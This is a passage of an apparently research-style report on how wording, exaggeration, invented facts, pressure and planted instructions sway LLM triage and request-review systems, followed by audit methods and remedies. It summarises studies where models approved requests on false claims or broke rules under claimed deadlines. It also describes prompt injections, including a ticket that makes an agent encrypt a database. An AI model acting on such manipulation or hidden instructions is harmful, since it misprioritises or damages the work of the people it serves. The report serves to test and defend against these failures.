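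The doctors became wary in return. One interpreted a graphic description of vomiting blood as "testing the boundaries" of whether the doctor would call back. If the description is true, it's an emergency. As in the Bayes example, once enough people use alarming language, a reader who discounts it may be right on average but badly wrong about a particular person.

The study also shows how hard it is to tell exaggeration from distress. One patient ignored the questions on the form and filled every field with a plea in capitals to see someone. Brenman and colleagues found that this behaviour often came from people who felt unable to navigate the system. They didn't measure how many patients overstated their symptoms.

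*Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* describes a more openly deceptive form of the practice. Some patients falsely complained of collapse, chest pain, palpitations or shortness of breath and received a yellow or orange triage colour instead of green, the colour for patients who can wait. The doctor would realise during the consultation that the complaint and the triage colour didn't match, but usually found it easier to treat the patient than to argue. In terms of the theory, lying had a large benefit, since green patients often waited many hours, and almost no penalty.

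People did the triage in both of these documented cases of gaming, and neither study reports how often the tactic worked. The South African patients also invented symptoms rather than changing their tone, and an LLM that reads only text would be even less likely than a nurse to catch that.

### Emotional appeals and invented facts

*The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two tactics directly, using 130 refund, insurance, banking and university requests. The written criteria clearly require each request to be denied because one required item, such as a receipt, is missing. The LLM reviewer received the criteria, a verified fact sheet and a customer's note that the prompt labelled as unverified. Only the note changed. In it, the customer either wrote neutrally, invented the missing fact, appealed to emotion, insulted and threatened the reviewer, or claimed that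 a supervisor had already approved the request.

The table shows how often the models wrongly approved requests with the neutral note, and the change in percentage points with each tactic.

| Model | Neutral note | Invented fact | Emotion | Insults and threats | Forged approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | 14.4% | +19.8 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | 5.6% | +5.7 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
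| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 0.5% | +8.9 | +2.6 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini, no reasoning | 5.9% | +22.1 | +0.5 | −1.3 | −2.3 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini, with reasoning | 9.5% | +28.2 | −0.5 | −4.1 | +32.6 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, with reasoning | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Emotional appeals and threats had almost no effect, but a single invented fact worked on every model run without reasoning. Reasoning reduced the effect of the invented fact to 4 points or less for DeepSeek, Luna and Haiku, but increased it for Seed. GPT-6.1-Sol, the only frontier model tested, approved none of the requests.

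Six of seven model settings approved a request more often when the same false claim came in a separate message, after a neutral "Noted." from the reviewer, than when it was part of the request. The gap was as large as 43 points, but a repeat run clearly confirmed the effect in only four settings. When the customer answered a denial with the invented fact, DeepSeek without reasoning approved 85.4% of requests, compared with 39.2% when a fresh request contained it. Emotional follow-ups succeeded less than 1% of the time. This matters for tools like TickIt, which reassess a ticket after every exchange, because a user unhappy with the first result can add a false claim.

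A desperate tone might have more effect in triage than it did in this comparison. Each request lacked one item that only a fact could supply, and the criteria gave no weight to feelings, but ESI does give weight to severe distress. The requests were also clear denials, whereas in the ChatGPT Health test a relative's reassuring remark affected borderline cases.

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) describes CRAFT, an automated attacker that studies an agent's policy and plans a conversation around it. Yao and colleagues report that CRAFT's false premises also worked better than emotional manipulation and insistence in airline bookings. Anger may have more influence where there is no written rule to apply. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that very aggressive customers could push agents into accommodating them too much. With passive customers, the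 agents often failed to take the initiative, so a calm person with a serious problem could also lose out.

*Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) reports much higher success rates for false claims. Seven models, including Claude Fable 5.1, read transcripts of sales calls in which the representative wrongly said that a deal fitted the customer's budget or timetable. They accepted the claim in 87% to 97% of 31 cases. But the models didn't have the price list or installation policy that contradicted the claim, so they had little chance of catching the error. A triage LLM that reads "the whole floor is offline" likewise has little chance of catching an exaggeration if it has no network data.

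Given the missing records as text, GPT-4o mini found more of the bad deals but also objected to good ones, and its share of exactly correct answers fell from 41% to 18%. A triage model with access to monitoring data could likewise start to flag honest tickets as suspect.

### False deadlines and claimed authority

Deadlines were the most effective form of pressure in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026). Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt mentioned an environmental regulation, but the certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others and took about a week to deliver instead of two or three days. An employee then applied one of nine forms of pressure. When the prompt stated the regulation neutrally and described weak enforcement, every model chose a certified supplier in at most 9% of runs if the employee claimed a deadline.

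The deadline doesn't explain all of that result. Under the same conditions but without pressure, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier only 8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash about 10%. The drop is convincing only for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, which fell from at least 84% to 9% and 0% respectively. An instruction to obey the law whatever the user asks brought Qwen back to 100% and GPT-OSS to 45%, but three models stayed at 0%. Each figure comes from at most 25 runs.

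The deadline also gave the models a real reason to choose differently, since the certified suppliers were slower. In IT triage, a deadline is likewise a real reason to raise a ticket's priority wherever the rules count deadlines towards urgency. A model that raises the priority because of a false deadline is applying those rules correctly to false information.

Claimed authority had less consistent effects. When the employee bluntly overrode the regulation, GPT-OSS still chose a certified supplier in 67% of runs, but Qwen did so in 12%. In the refund experiment, a forged supervisor approval swayed only Seed with reasoning on, which then approved 42.1% of the requests.

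*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users could pressure a support agent into breaking a strict rule. The agent was allowed to change a customer's email address only if the system reported that the customer had passed verification. Simulated users without valid verification claimed authority, cited sources, said that others agreed or repeated themselves. Five of seven models never made the change in 960 such conversations each, and they still served at least 98% of verified customers. Repetition never worked on any model. Ministral 3B, a small model, made the change in 36% of the conversations where users claimed authority and in at most 5% of those with any other kind of pressure.

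This good result may not extend to triage. In a separate test from the same study, users pushed the models to abandon correct answers to exam-style questions. Llama 3.3 70B, which never broke the verification rule, gave way in 96% to 100% of those conversations, while the two GPT-6 models gave way in at most 25%. Assigning a triage level is more like answering an exam question than handling the email change, because the model has to make a judgment and the prompt contains no rule that decides it. But more forceful wording added little. Models were nearly always most likely to give in at the first challenge, and stronger statements made the GPT-6 models less likely to concede.

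Newer models also resisted pressure in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026). Nine models estimated account balances for an auditor, and the client's finance chief then objected, without offering evidence, that the estimate was too high. No model lowered its estimate significantly. When the finance chief hinted at a job for the auditor, eight of the nine reported this within the audit firm.

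But when models in that study did yield, they moved towards the more cautious estimate, mostly when the auditor's colleagues asked them to. A user who exaggerates a ticket's urgency is also asking for the cautious option, which is a higher priority. The models' resistance to clients who wanted less caution is therefore weak evidence that a triage model would resist this user.

### Spotting an exaggerator

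A model could discount a patient's report if it recognized that the patient was exaggerating. In BayesBench, the best models gave the correct one of four reporting styles a probability of about 0.80 by the middle of the conversation, but this didn't reliably improve their urgency estimates. When Samanta and colleagues added the inferred style to the prompt, the errors of several medium and large models fell.

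A clinic should be careful with that method because it amounts to adding a label such as "hypochondriac" to the record. In the tests of stigmatizing labels, a psychiatric history could lead models to pass over patients who later deteriorated. Simulated exaggerators also play a fixed role, whereas a real patient who exaggerates one day may have chest pain a few days later.

### Planted instructions

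Prompt injection is possible because an LLM receives the desk's instructions and the user's text in the same form. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct injections, which the user writes, from indirect ones, which arrive in something else the model reads, such as a retrieved document.

The highest success rate in medicine comes from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. Injections in simulated patient dialogues led three commercial models to recommend unsafe or unsuitable treatment in 102 of 108 trials (94.4%). Two models failed every time, and the third failed in 30 of 36 trials. The three included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, according to Asan Medical Center, where the lead researcher works. Both are small and long out of date. Some injections used fake guidelines and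 research, so they were partly false evidence rather than just instructions. The trials measured treatment advice, so they don't show how often such text would change a triage level.

Groups of LLM agents that discuss a case together are also vulnerable. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, inserted a single passage into such cases, and the attack succeeded in up to 61% of them. Discussion did not consistently protect the agents, much as it failed to remove the effect of a patient's race. Existing defences missed injections that looked like ordinary clinical text.

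A model that had followed the planted passage usually rejected it when asked to check it against the patient's findings. Sakib and colleagues built a defence on this check, which cut the success rate of planted passages to between 4% and 7% on one set of medical exam questions. The same check would help an IT desk less if the ticket contains no independent findings to compare with the claim.

A raw success rate can also mislead, because an injection that changes an answer's format may count the same as one that causes a patient to be sent home. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of 9,697 medical cases that includes triage, therefore scores the severity of harm separately from whether the attack succeeds.

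The evidence for IT tickets is a scenario from the security company Trend Micro. *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes an agent that reads a support ticket during routine triage, follows instructions hidden in it and encrypts every customer email in a database. The agent can do this only because it has permission to change the database. If an LLM can only return ratings of impact and urgency, a planted instruction can at worst put tickets in the wrong order, though that could still delay work on something important, such as payroll backups.

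All of these injections were demonstrations by researchers or a vendor. The research literature doesn't appear to record a real case of somebody jumping an LLM's triage queue, whether by exaggerating or by planting instructions. That is poor evidence that nobody does it, because a successful exaggeration looks like any other high-priority ticket, and a technician who opens it and finds a trivial problem may just deal with it, as the Western Cape doctors did.

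## How to test a triage system for reliance on wording

Successful exaggeration is hard to spot in a live queue, but a help desk or hospital can test beforehand how its system responds to wording. The basic tool is the minimal pair, and most of the work is ruling out other reasons for a change in the decision.

### CheckList and contrast sets

The method, called metamorphic testing, comes from software engineering. When a program's correct output is hard to determine, testers can still check how the output changes when they alter the input in a known way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to language models with a toolkit called CheckList.

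One kind of CheckList test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, swapping "Cuba" for "Canada" in a tweet to an airline shouldn't change whether a program rates the tweet as positive or negative. Location swaps like this changed the result of Google's commercial service in 20.8% of tests. Another kind makes a change that should push the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make its rating more positive. Neither kind of test requires anyone to label the tweets.

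In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to examples from ten existing test sets so that the correct answer changed. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited examples. Their strictest measure gives credit only if a model gets every version of an example right. About a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 good examples, so a help desk could build a test of this kind.

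A triage audit needs to check that priority stays the same when only the wording changes, and that it changes when a difference in the problem warrants it. Adding "URGENT!!!" to a request for a new email-signature logo shouldn't change its priority, but changing what has broken in an incident report often should.

### The audit in order

1. List the wording that might sway the system, such as "urgent", capitals, anger, job titles, reassuring remarks and labels for the patient.
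2. Build minimal pairs by adding each cue to real cases that lack it and removing it from real cases that contain it.
3. Have experts confirm that severity is the same in both versions.
4. Run each version several times.
5. Count the cases that moved up and the cases that moved down separately.
6. Break these counts down by the true severity of the case.
7. Build new pairs that keep the tone and change one decisive fact, and run those too.

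The list in step 1 depends on the desk's rules. A job title belongs on it only if the desk doesn't use seniority to set priority. Gardner and colleagues also advise writing the edits without checking them against a model, because a test built around one model's mistakes may miss the next model's mistakes.

For step 3, the experts shouldn't know which version they're reading, and no expert should rate both versions of a case. That lets them apply the normal triage rules without guessing what the test is about. If the ratings differ between versions, the auditor can drop the pair, much as Gourabathina and colleagues repeated their analysis on cases where the physicians' majority judgment hadn't changed.

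### Counting flips in 400 pairs

Suppose a company runs each of 400 tickets through its triage system twice, once without the word "urgent" and once with it. Adding the word raises the priority of 36 tickets, lowers it for 12 and leaves 352 unchanged.

The flip rate counts every change:

(36 + 12) / 400 = 12%

The net shift subtracts one direction from the other:

(36 − 12) / 400 = 6 percentage points

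McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the imbalance. It ignores the 352 unchanged tickets. If the word had no effect, each of the 48 changes would be as likely to go up as down, like 48 coin tosses. The difference between ups and downs would then average 0, with a variance of 48. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by that variance:

(36 − 12)² / (36 + 12) = 576 / 48 = 12.0

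Values above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. An exact calculation puts the probability of a split at least as uneven as 36 to 12 at about 1 in 1,400, so the company can be fairly confident that adding the word tends to raise priority.

The test needs more than a few changes, because with only four, even a 4–0 split would happen by chance one time in eight. It also assumes that the tickets are independent. Twenty tickets, each tested with twenty different urgent phrases, make 400 pairs but only twenty independent observations.

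The direction of the changes matters because two cues with similar flip rates can have opposite effects. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added single lines of background to 352 children's emergency records. A line about stable housing changed the ESI level that the small model Qwen2.5-7B assigned in 18.8% of cases, and a line about unstable housing changed it in 18.2%. Nearly all the changes for stable housing were towards less urgency, while most of those for unstable housing were towards more.

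### Random variation between identical runs

Some of the company's 48 flips might have happened without the word "urgent". To find out how many, it can run the plain tickets a second time. Suppose 24 of the 400 get a different priority, 12 higher and 12 lower, and that running the "urgent" versions twice also moves 12 higher and 12 lower.

Random variation would then account for all 12 tickets that moved down in the original test and 12 of the 36 that moved up, leaving 24 flips attributable to the word. Half of the 12% flip rate would be noise, but the net shift is still 6 points because random changes in the two directions roughly cancel out.

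Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, work out the general relationship for decisions with two possible outcomes, such as "high priority" or "not high priority". If the chance of "high" is p₁ without the cue and p₂ with it, the expected flip rate for a case is

½ (f₁ + f₂) + (p₂ − p₁)², where f₁ = 2p₁(1 − p₁) and f₂ = 2p₂(1 − p₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the rates at which two identical runs disagree for each version. Because the formula squares the cue's effect, small effects barely raise the flip rate. For example, a ticket might have a 30% chance of being rated "high", rising to 40% when the user adds "urgent". Identical runs disagree 42% of the time without the word and 48% with it, an average of 45%, while the expected flip rate between the versions is 46%. The ten-point effect adds only one point, so a flip rate no higher than the noise doesn't prove that a system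 ignores the cue. With enough tickets, the net shift would show the full ten points.

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented patient cases through Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times each, with no changes between runs. Two runs disagreed about a given decision 8.7% of the time on average. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, which the prompt hadn't defined clearly. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its developer predicted it. An auditor therefore can't assume that a rate measured for one decision by one model applies to another model, or even to another decision by the same model.

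The researchers' pilot shows how easily noise can look like bias. It covered four patients, with six decisions each. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of the 24 decisions, while repeating the original description changed 5. The researchers later found that they had reworded one prompt for the reference version, which could have inflated both counts.

The usual way to reduce random variation is to set the model's temperature to zero, since temperature controls how much chance enters its choice of words. This eliminated differences between repeated runs in three of four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. A model they reached over the internet still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias, found much less variation at the same setting, with 2 changes in 499 repeated cases on Gemini 3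 Flash. But the repeat test used a different hosting service from the main audit, so the figure only approximates the random variation in the main audit.

Taking the majority of five answers helps too, but it removed only 39% of the disagreement in Claude Haiku 4.5. It changes what the auditor is testing, unless the live system also takes a majority vote. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing the versions in random order and recording when each run took place, because a provider can update a model without changing its name.

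### Comparing the cue with a neutral edit

Repeating identical text doesn't show whether the system reacts to almost any edit. In Aljohani and colleagues' test, adding a line about commercial insurance changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 19.9% of cases, and adding a line about having no insurance changed it in 19.6%. Either result could look like an effect of insurance if compared only with the unedited record, but much of the change in both cases could come simply from adding a line.

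Yang, Levy and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* (2026) that auditors should compare the effect of changing a cue with the effect of a harmless paraphrase that changes about as many words. In one test on medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, while paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time. The two edits should be similar in size because larger edits can change more answers. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed text from 5% to 60%, a small Llama model changed its advice about home care 14% of the time instead of 6%.

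They then reran the MedPerturb tests of tone and gender on two Llama 3.1 models. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, the edit's effect exceeded random variation, but in 12 of those 14 it did not stand out from the effect of paraphrasing. Across several measures, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for the colorful tone on the smaller model.

This weakens the evidence that those models respond to tone or gender in particular. It doesn't show that the models ignore either, because the test had only 100 cases and a strict threshold for significance. The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would make an effect of tone harder to detect.

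A hospital may also care less than a researcher about whether a model reacts to emotional language in particular or to any rewording. Either way, a patient can wait too long because of how she phrased her message. Comparing emotional rewrites with neutral paraphrases is more useful for choosing a remedy, because a filter for emotional language won't fix a model that reacts to every edit.

### Changing one decisive fact

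A program that rates every ticket "high" would pass all the tests so far, because its flip rate and random variation are both zero. The audit therefore also has to include changes that should affect the decision.

An auditor could keep the polite tone of the ticket about the failed payroll backups and add that a second backup system made a complete copy last night and that someone has restored it successfully. The payroll data would no longer be at risk, so the priority should fall. The table shows how three simple systems would do on many such pairs of original and edited tickets.

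| System | Decisions that change when only "urgent" is added | Decisions that change when a decisive fact changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rates everything "high" | 0% | 0% |
| Follows the word "urgent" | 100% | 0% |
| Judges severity correctly | 0% | 100% |

Aljohani and colleagues ran this check on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained further on triage cases. Background details such as race and insurance rarely changed its answers. To make sure that it wasn't simply ignoring added text, they added facts that should make a child more urgent:

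| Added fact | Original model: cases made more urgent | Further-trained model: cases made more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Having a seizure on arrival | 85.8% | 100% |
| Severe breathing trouble, low oxygen | 85.8% | 92.6% |
| New confusion | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| Pain of 10 out of 10, inconsolable | 63.9% | 89.8% |

After further training, the model was less sensitive to background details and more sensitive to danger signs. Even a perfect model may score below 100% on some lines, because a child already placed at level 1 can't move to a more urgent level.

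The results for MedLLaMA2-7B show why the danger-sign test is necessary. On a separate set of handbook cases, the model kept its answer after 97.2% of demographic edits, slightly more often than the further-trained Qwen model. But the researchers report the danger-sign test only for the two Qwen models, so it is unclear whether MedLLaMA2-7B is fair or pays little attention to anything added at the end of a record.

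Consistency between runs can be equally misleading. Heerschap and colleagues also tested a version of their triage tool with extra rules. It assigned the same ESI level in all 20 runs of every case, while the version without the rules varied. But on the larger set of real patients, the version with the rules under-triaged 29.8%, compared with 13.1% for the version without them.

Models can also stick to a decision when the fact that should decide it changes. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), LLMs decided whether patients were eligible for clinical trials and gave reasons for rejecting them. The researchers then edited each record so that the reason no longer applied. The best of the ordinary LLM methods changed its decision in only 65% of cases. However, a clinician judged only about 80% of a sample of the edits to be valid, even after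 another LLM had filtered out contradictory ones. An auditor who has an LLM write the pairs of records should expect to discard some of them.

A system that passes both halves may still have faults that the tests missed. As Gardner and colleagues point out, nobody can write every relevant variation of a case.

### Choosing a yardstick

Testers can count flips without knowing each ticket's correct priority, but they need it to decide which flips do harm. If adding "urgent" raises a minor ticket, the word has caused over-triage. If it raises a severe ticket to the right level, the system under-triaged the calm version. The 36 tickets that moved up in the example could be mostly one kind or the other, and the company would need a different fix for each.

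Three yardsticks are available, and each has blind spots:

| Yardstick | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Priority recorded at the time | Already exists for thousands of cases | Mistakes by staff who reacted to the same wording |
| Majority of experts | Can apply the written rules to both versions | Facts missing from the text, and biases the experts share |
| What happened later | Doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the wording | Danger that quick action averted, and suffering that left no lasting harm |

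*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) scores models against the levels that nurses assigned, on the grounds that these reflect the standard in routine care. That is reasonable for testing how well a model predicts a nurse's decision, but in an audit of wording, such as stigmatizing labels, it can reward a model for copying the nurses' shortcuts.

Experts can correct such labels, but they don't always agree. When two critical care clinicians scored the output of Heerschap and colleagues' tools on a six-point scale, they gave identical scores 68% of the time for one tool and 49% for the other. Most disagreements were by one point. An audit that keeps only the cases experts agree on would lose many borderline ones, where wording is most likely to matter.

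Later outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, which is why the test of stigmatizing labels used patients who later deteriorated. But outcomes can understate urgency. A patient with a kidney stone can be in agony and need prompt care without ever deteriorating. In IT, a failing disk that a technician repairs in time can look like a minor fault in the records. A sensible compromise is to have experts judge the pairs and to use outcomes to check the severe cases.

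Whichever yardstick the auditor chooses, the results need to be separate for each level of severity. Zhu and colleagues calculate under-triage this way:

under-triage at level k = patients at level k whom the model rated less urgent / all patients at level k

An overall under-triage rate can hide failures on the most severe cases because those cases are rare. In one set of 180,057 emergency visits from Boston, 3.1% of patients were at ESI level 1. A system that under-triaged all of them and nobody else would have an overall rate of 3.1%, below the 5% limit that trauma systems aim for.

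The size of the error matters too. Both of Heerschap and colleagues' tools under-triaged most level 1 patients, but the tool with extra rules put 45.1% of them two or more levels too low, compared with only 1.9% for the tool without. Breaking results down by complaint also showed that the better tool's under-triage rate for sudden neurological problems was 26.3%, twice its overall rate.

### Testing the system as deployed

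The audit should use the live system's answer format and temperature. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that a model's triage can differ depending on whether it answers with a single letter or in free text. Temperature can also change the measured effect of a word. Suppose "urgent" raises the chance of a high rating from 45% to 55%. A system that samples its answers will give, on average, ten more high ratings per hundred such tickets. At temperature zero, the model always gives the likelier answer, so all of those tickets would change to a high rating. If the word raised the chance from 60% to 90%, no ratings would change at temperature zero, but a live system that samples would give an average of thirty more high ratings per hundred.

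An LLM is only one part of a triage system. Other software may shorten the ticket, look up similar cases, extract the rating from the answer and apply the priority matrix. Any of these steps can remove or introduce an effect of wording. A fair test therefore submits both versions of a ticket through the normal entry form and compares the final priorities. For a tool that keeps reassessing a ticket, like TickIt, each pair should be two versions of a whole conversation.

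A single model's results don't apply to a team of models either. Discussion didn't remove the bias in *Disparity Laundering*, so an auditor can't assume that it will elsewhere. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) tests this on a larger scale with a simulated disaster. In one arrangement, a single model assesses patients, allocates beds and checks its own decisions. In the other, four models assess, three allocate and two check. The checkers might catch a biased assessment, or the extra steps might make its source harder to find. Comparing the team's final decisions shows whether they are biased, and recording each model's output shows where the bias starts.

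### Rankings that contradict themselves

Some systems compare two cases at a time and combine the results into a queue, instead of assigning levels. A model might put the payroll backups ahead of a broken printer, the printer ahead of the logo, and the logo ahead of the payroll backups. No queue can satisfy all three choices. Statisticians call this a circular triad.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, a study subtitled "A Tale of Triads and Triage", measured how often LLMs do this. They used the coefficient of consistency, which dates from 1940:

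ζ = 1 − T / T_max

T is the number of circular triads, and T_max is the largest number possible for n cases. T_max is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. Five tickets can form at most five circular triads, so ζ is 1 with no circular triads and 0.8 with one.

A model can be free of contradictions and still produce a different queue each time. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also ran the ranking twice and calculated Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order in both queues minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical queues and about 0 for unrelated ones.

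They tested three small open models on 500 emergency patients. Comparing every possible pair would have taken 124,750 questions per model, so each run used a random 40% of them. The table adds the approximate share of three-patient groups that were circular, calculated from ζ. Deciding each pair by coin toss would make 25% of the groups circular.

| Model | ζ | Circular groups of three | τ between two runs |
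|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.900 | 2.5% | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.839 | 4.0% | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.819 | 4.5% | 0.897 |

The study concludes that no model is best on both measures, with Llama the most consistent within a run and Qwen the most stable between runs. For emergency patients, only the finding about Llama holds up. The models' values of τ, which measure stability between runs, differ by about 0.002, far too little to choose a model by. With all three models, about one pair of patients in twenty changed order between runs. Qwen's lead is clearer in one of the study's three sets of homelessness cases.

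The researchers suggest starting by having the model compare every pair in a small sample, which takes 435 comparisons for 30 cases. If ζ is low, the model's judgments conflict with each other, and collecting more of them won't help. If ζ is high but the queue changes between runs, more comparisons should make it more stable.

Neither measure detects reliance on wording. A model that ranked tickets by how many times they contained "urgent" could score a perfect 1 on both. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. To test for reliance on wording, an auditor has to add the cue to one ticket, rank the whole set again and see how many places the ticket moves. Reranking the unchanged set shows how far the ticket would have moved anyway. The auditor should also vary which ticket comes first in each comparison, because LLMs can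 favour a ticket for its position.

### What regulators say about wording changes

Medical regulators have recognised the problem, but none appears to have prescribed a minimal-pair test for triage. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The paper proposes evaluating these devices before sale partly through a competency assessment loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify.

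According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the paper also warns that older methods may not work because these devices' inputs and outputs are too varied for testers to cover a representative sample. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, notes in its summary of the FDA's concerns that small changes in a prompt can produce different responses and that nobody can test every prompt before launch.

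Minimal pairs partly avoid this difficulty because they measure only the effect of particular changes that an auditor has reason to worry about, rather than covering every possible message. A competency assessment could include a few hundred of them.

LLMs can also vary at random, answering the same prompt differently, according to a report from the AI Airlock programme run by the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator. The workshop behind the report dealt with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and recommended changes to official guidance on AI errors.

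The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a general framework for managing AI risk. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that it calls for safety and accountability but provides no way to measure them in an AI agent's actions. Under their own reporting procedure, auditors publish each flip rate next to the rate for identical runs, separately for every type of decision, and state the settings they used. IT help desks generally fall outside medical device rules, so a company that wants such an audit will usually have to require it from its supplier or do it itself.

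## Ways to reduce reliance on wording, and how well they work

When an audit finds that a system relies on wording, its developers can change the prompt, give the model less of the original text, train it differently or have a person check its answers. Researchers have mostly tested whether these remedies make triage more accurate rather than whether they reduce the reliance on wording.

### Prompts that follow the triage algorithm

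The easiest remedy is a stepwise prompt. The developer writes out the ESI's decision points as questions and tells the model to answer them in order before it gives a level. None of those questions can be answered from the word "urgent", so the word should have less influence than when the model picks a level immediately.

The best evidence that a structured stepwise prompt improves accuracy comes from *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), which used the records of 16,107 adult walk-in visits to one German emergency department. Agreement with the nurses' ESI levels ranged from a QWK of 0.18 to 0.747. The highest score came from a structured stepwise prompt, the only one to reach substantial agreement, and the researchers conclude that this kind of prompt seems to matter more than the choice or size of model. Most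 models were overconfident, and repeated runs varied substantially in 23% of cases.

These results measure accuracy and stability, but not the effect of changing a case's wording. Nurses had also entered much of the information as complaint categories and vital signs, so the records probably contained little of the patients' own tone. The benefit may not carry over to messier input. Srirag and colleagues found that, in simulated conversations, a plain prompt beat one that had models pick out vital signs and red flags before applying the ESI steps.

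A cue can also affect a single step. At decision point B, the model has to judge whether the situation is high-risk, and it can wrongly answer "no" because the patient's husband thinks it's only heartburn. But the mistake is then easier to find, since an auditor can compare the step-by-step answers for the two versions of a minimal pair and see where they differ.

### Extracting the facts first

A more thorough remedy is to hide the original text from the part of the system that assigns the priority. An LLM reads the ticket and fills in fixed fields, such as the number of people affected. A rule or a second model then sets the priority from those fields alone. If both versions of a minimal pair produce the same fields, a fixed rule will give them the same priority.

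Here is an invented ticket: "URGENT!!! Total disaster, NOBODY can work! The third-floor printer is dead again. I've been running down to the second floor to print all morning." The table shows two possible extractions from it, with priorities from the Cabinet Office's matrix.

| Field | Correct extraction | Extraction with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Third-floor printer | Third-floor printer |
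| People unable to work | None | Everyone on the floor |
| Workaround | Second-floor printer | Second-floor printer |
| Deadline | None | None |
| Impact | Low | High |
| Urgency | Low | Low |
| Priority | P5 | P2 |

When the fields are extracted correctly, the capitals and the word "disaster" have no effect because no field records them. In the faulty version, the LLM takes "NOBODY can work" literally, although the writer has been printing downstairs all morning, and that error alone moves the ticket from P5 to P2. The rule works correctly both times, but the LLM that fills in the fields still reads the angry text, so the shortcut can return during extraction. An auditor should compare the extracted fields as well as the final priorities.

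Fixed fields also leave less room for a planted instruction, although the LLM that fills them in still reads it. They remove more of the original wording than having a model rewrite a note in neutral language does. When notes contained stigmatizing language, such rewriting helped less than extra reasoning did.

Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a system of this kind for the notes that nurses write during triage calls:

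1. GPT-5.2 extracts the patient's age, sex and reasons for calling.
2. A search narrows 314 nursing guidelines to a few candidates, and the model picks one.
3. The model answers every yes-or-no question in that guideline, such as whether the patient is vomiting blood.
4. A fixed rule selects the most urgent level of care that has a "yes" answer.

On 566 invented cases, the system chose the right level of care 95% of the time, compared with 47% when the same model chose directly. Over-triage fell from 44% to 2%. Part of the gap arises because the publisher of the guidelines wrote each case to test one particular question in them, and the model working alone didn't have the guidelines. The cases are also short, orderly notes that leave out occupations and social background, so we can infer little from them about how the system would handle a panicking caller or a stigmatizing label.

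Heerschap and colleagues got the opposite result. In the version of their triage tool with extra rules, a statistical model set the ESI level from age, sex, two chronic conditions, nine complaint categories and a list of yes-or-no symptoms. It matched the recorded level for 42.8% of patients, compared with 57.5% when GPT-5.2 assigned the level itself. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers measured the statistical model's accuracy on the same patients they had used to fit it. Among patients with injuries, the statistical model under-triaged 48.6%, compared with 14.2% for GPT-5.2. The two versions used different LLMs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the yes-or-no fields, but the researchers suggest that these fields may have left out information the statistical model needed.

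Both systems record a symptom as absent if nobody mentioned it, which is risky with people who understate their problems. The clerk who reported the failed payroll backups didn't say how many employees depend on them. If the system assumes the number is one, her modest wording leads to a low impact rating. Recording the number as "not stated" avoids this, as long as it prompts somebody to ask her. Neither evaluation compared differently worded versions of the same case, so it is unknown how much the systems reduce cue effects, if at all.

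### Checking claims against records

Extraction doesn't check whether a statement is true. If a user invents a client meeting at noon, it will still appear in the deadline field. A desk can reduce this risk by filling in fields from sources the user doesn't control, such as monitoring software or the number of people logged in to a service. For the printer ticket, network data could show that one device is offline and everyone else on the floor is working normally.

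The same check helps people who write calmly. The backup log would show nine failures in a row even if the clerk had mentioned only "a small backup issue".

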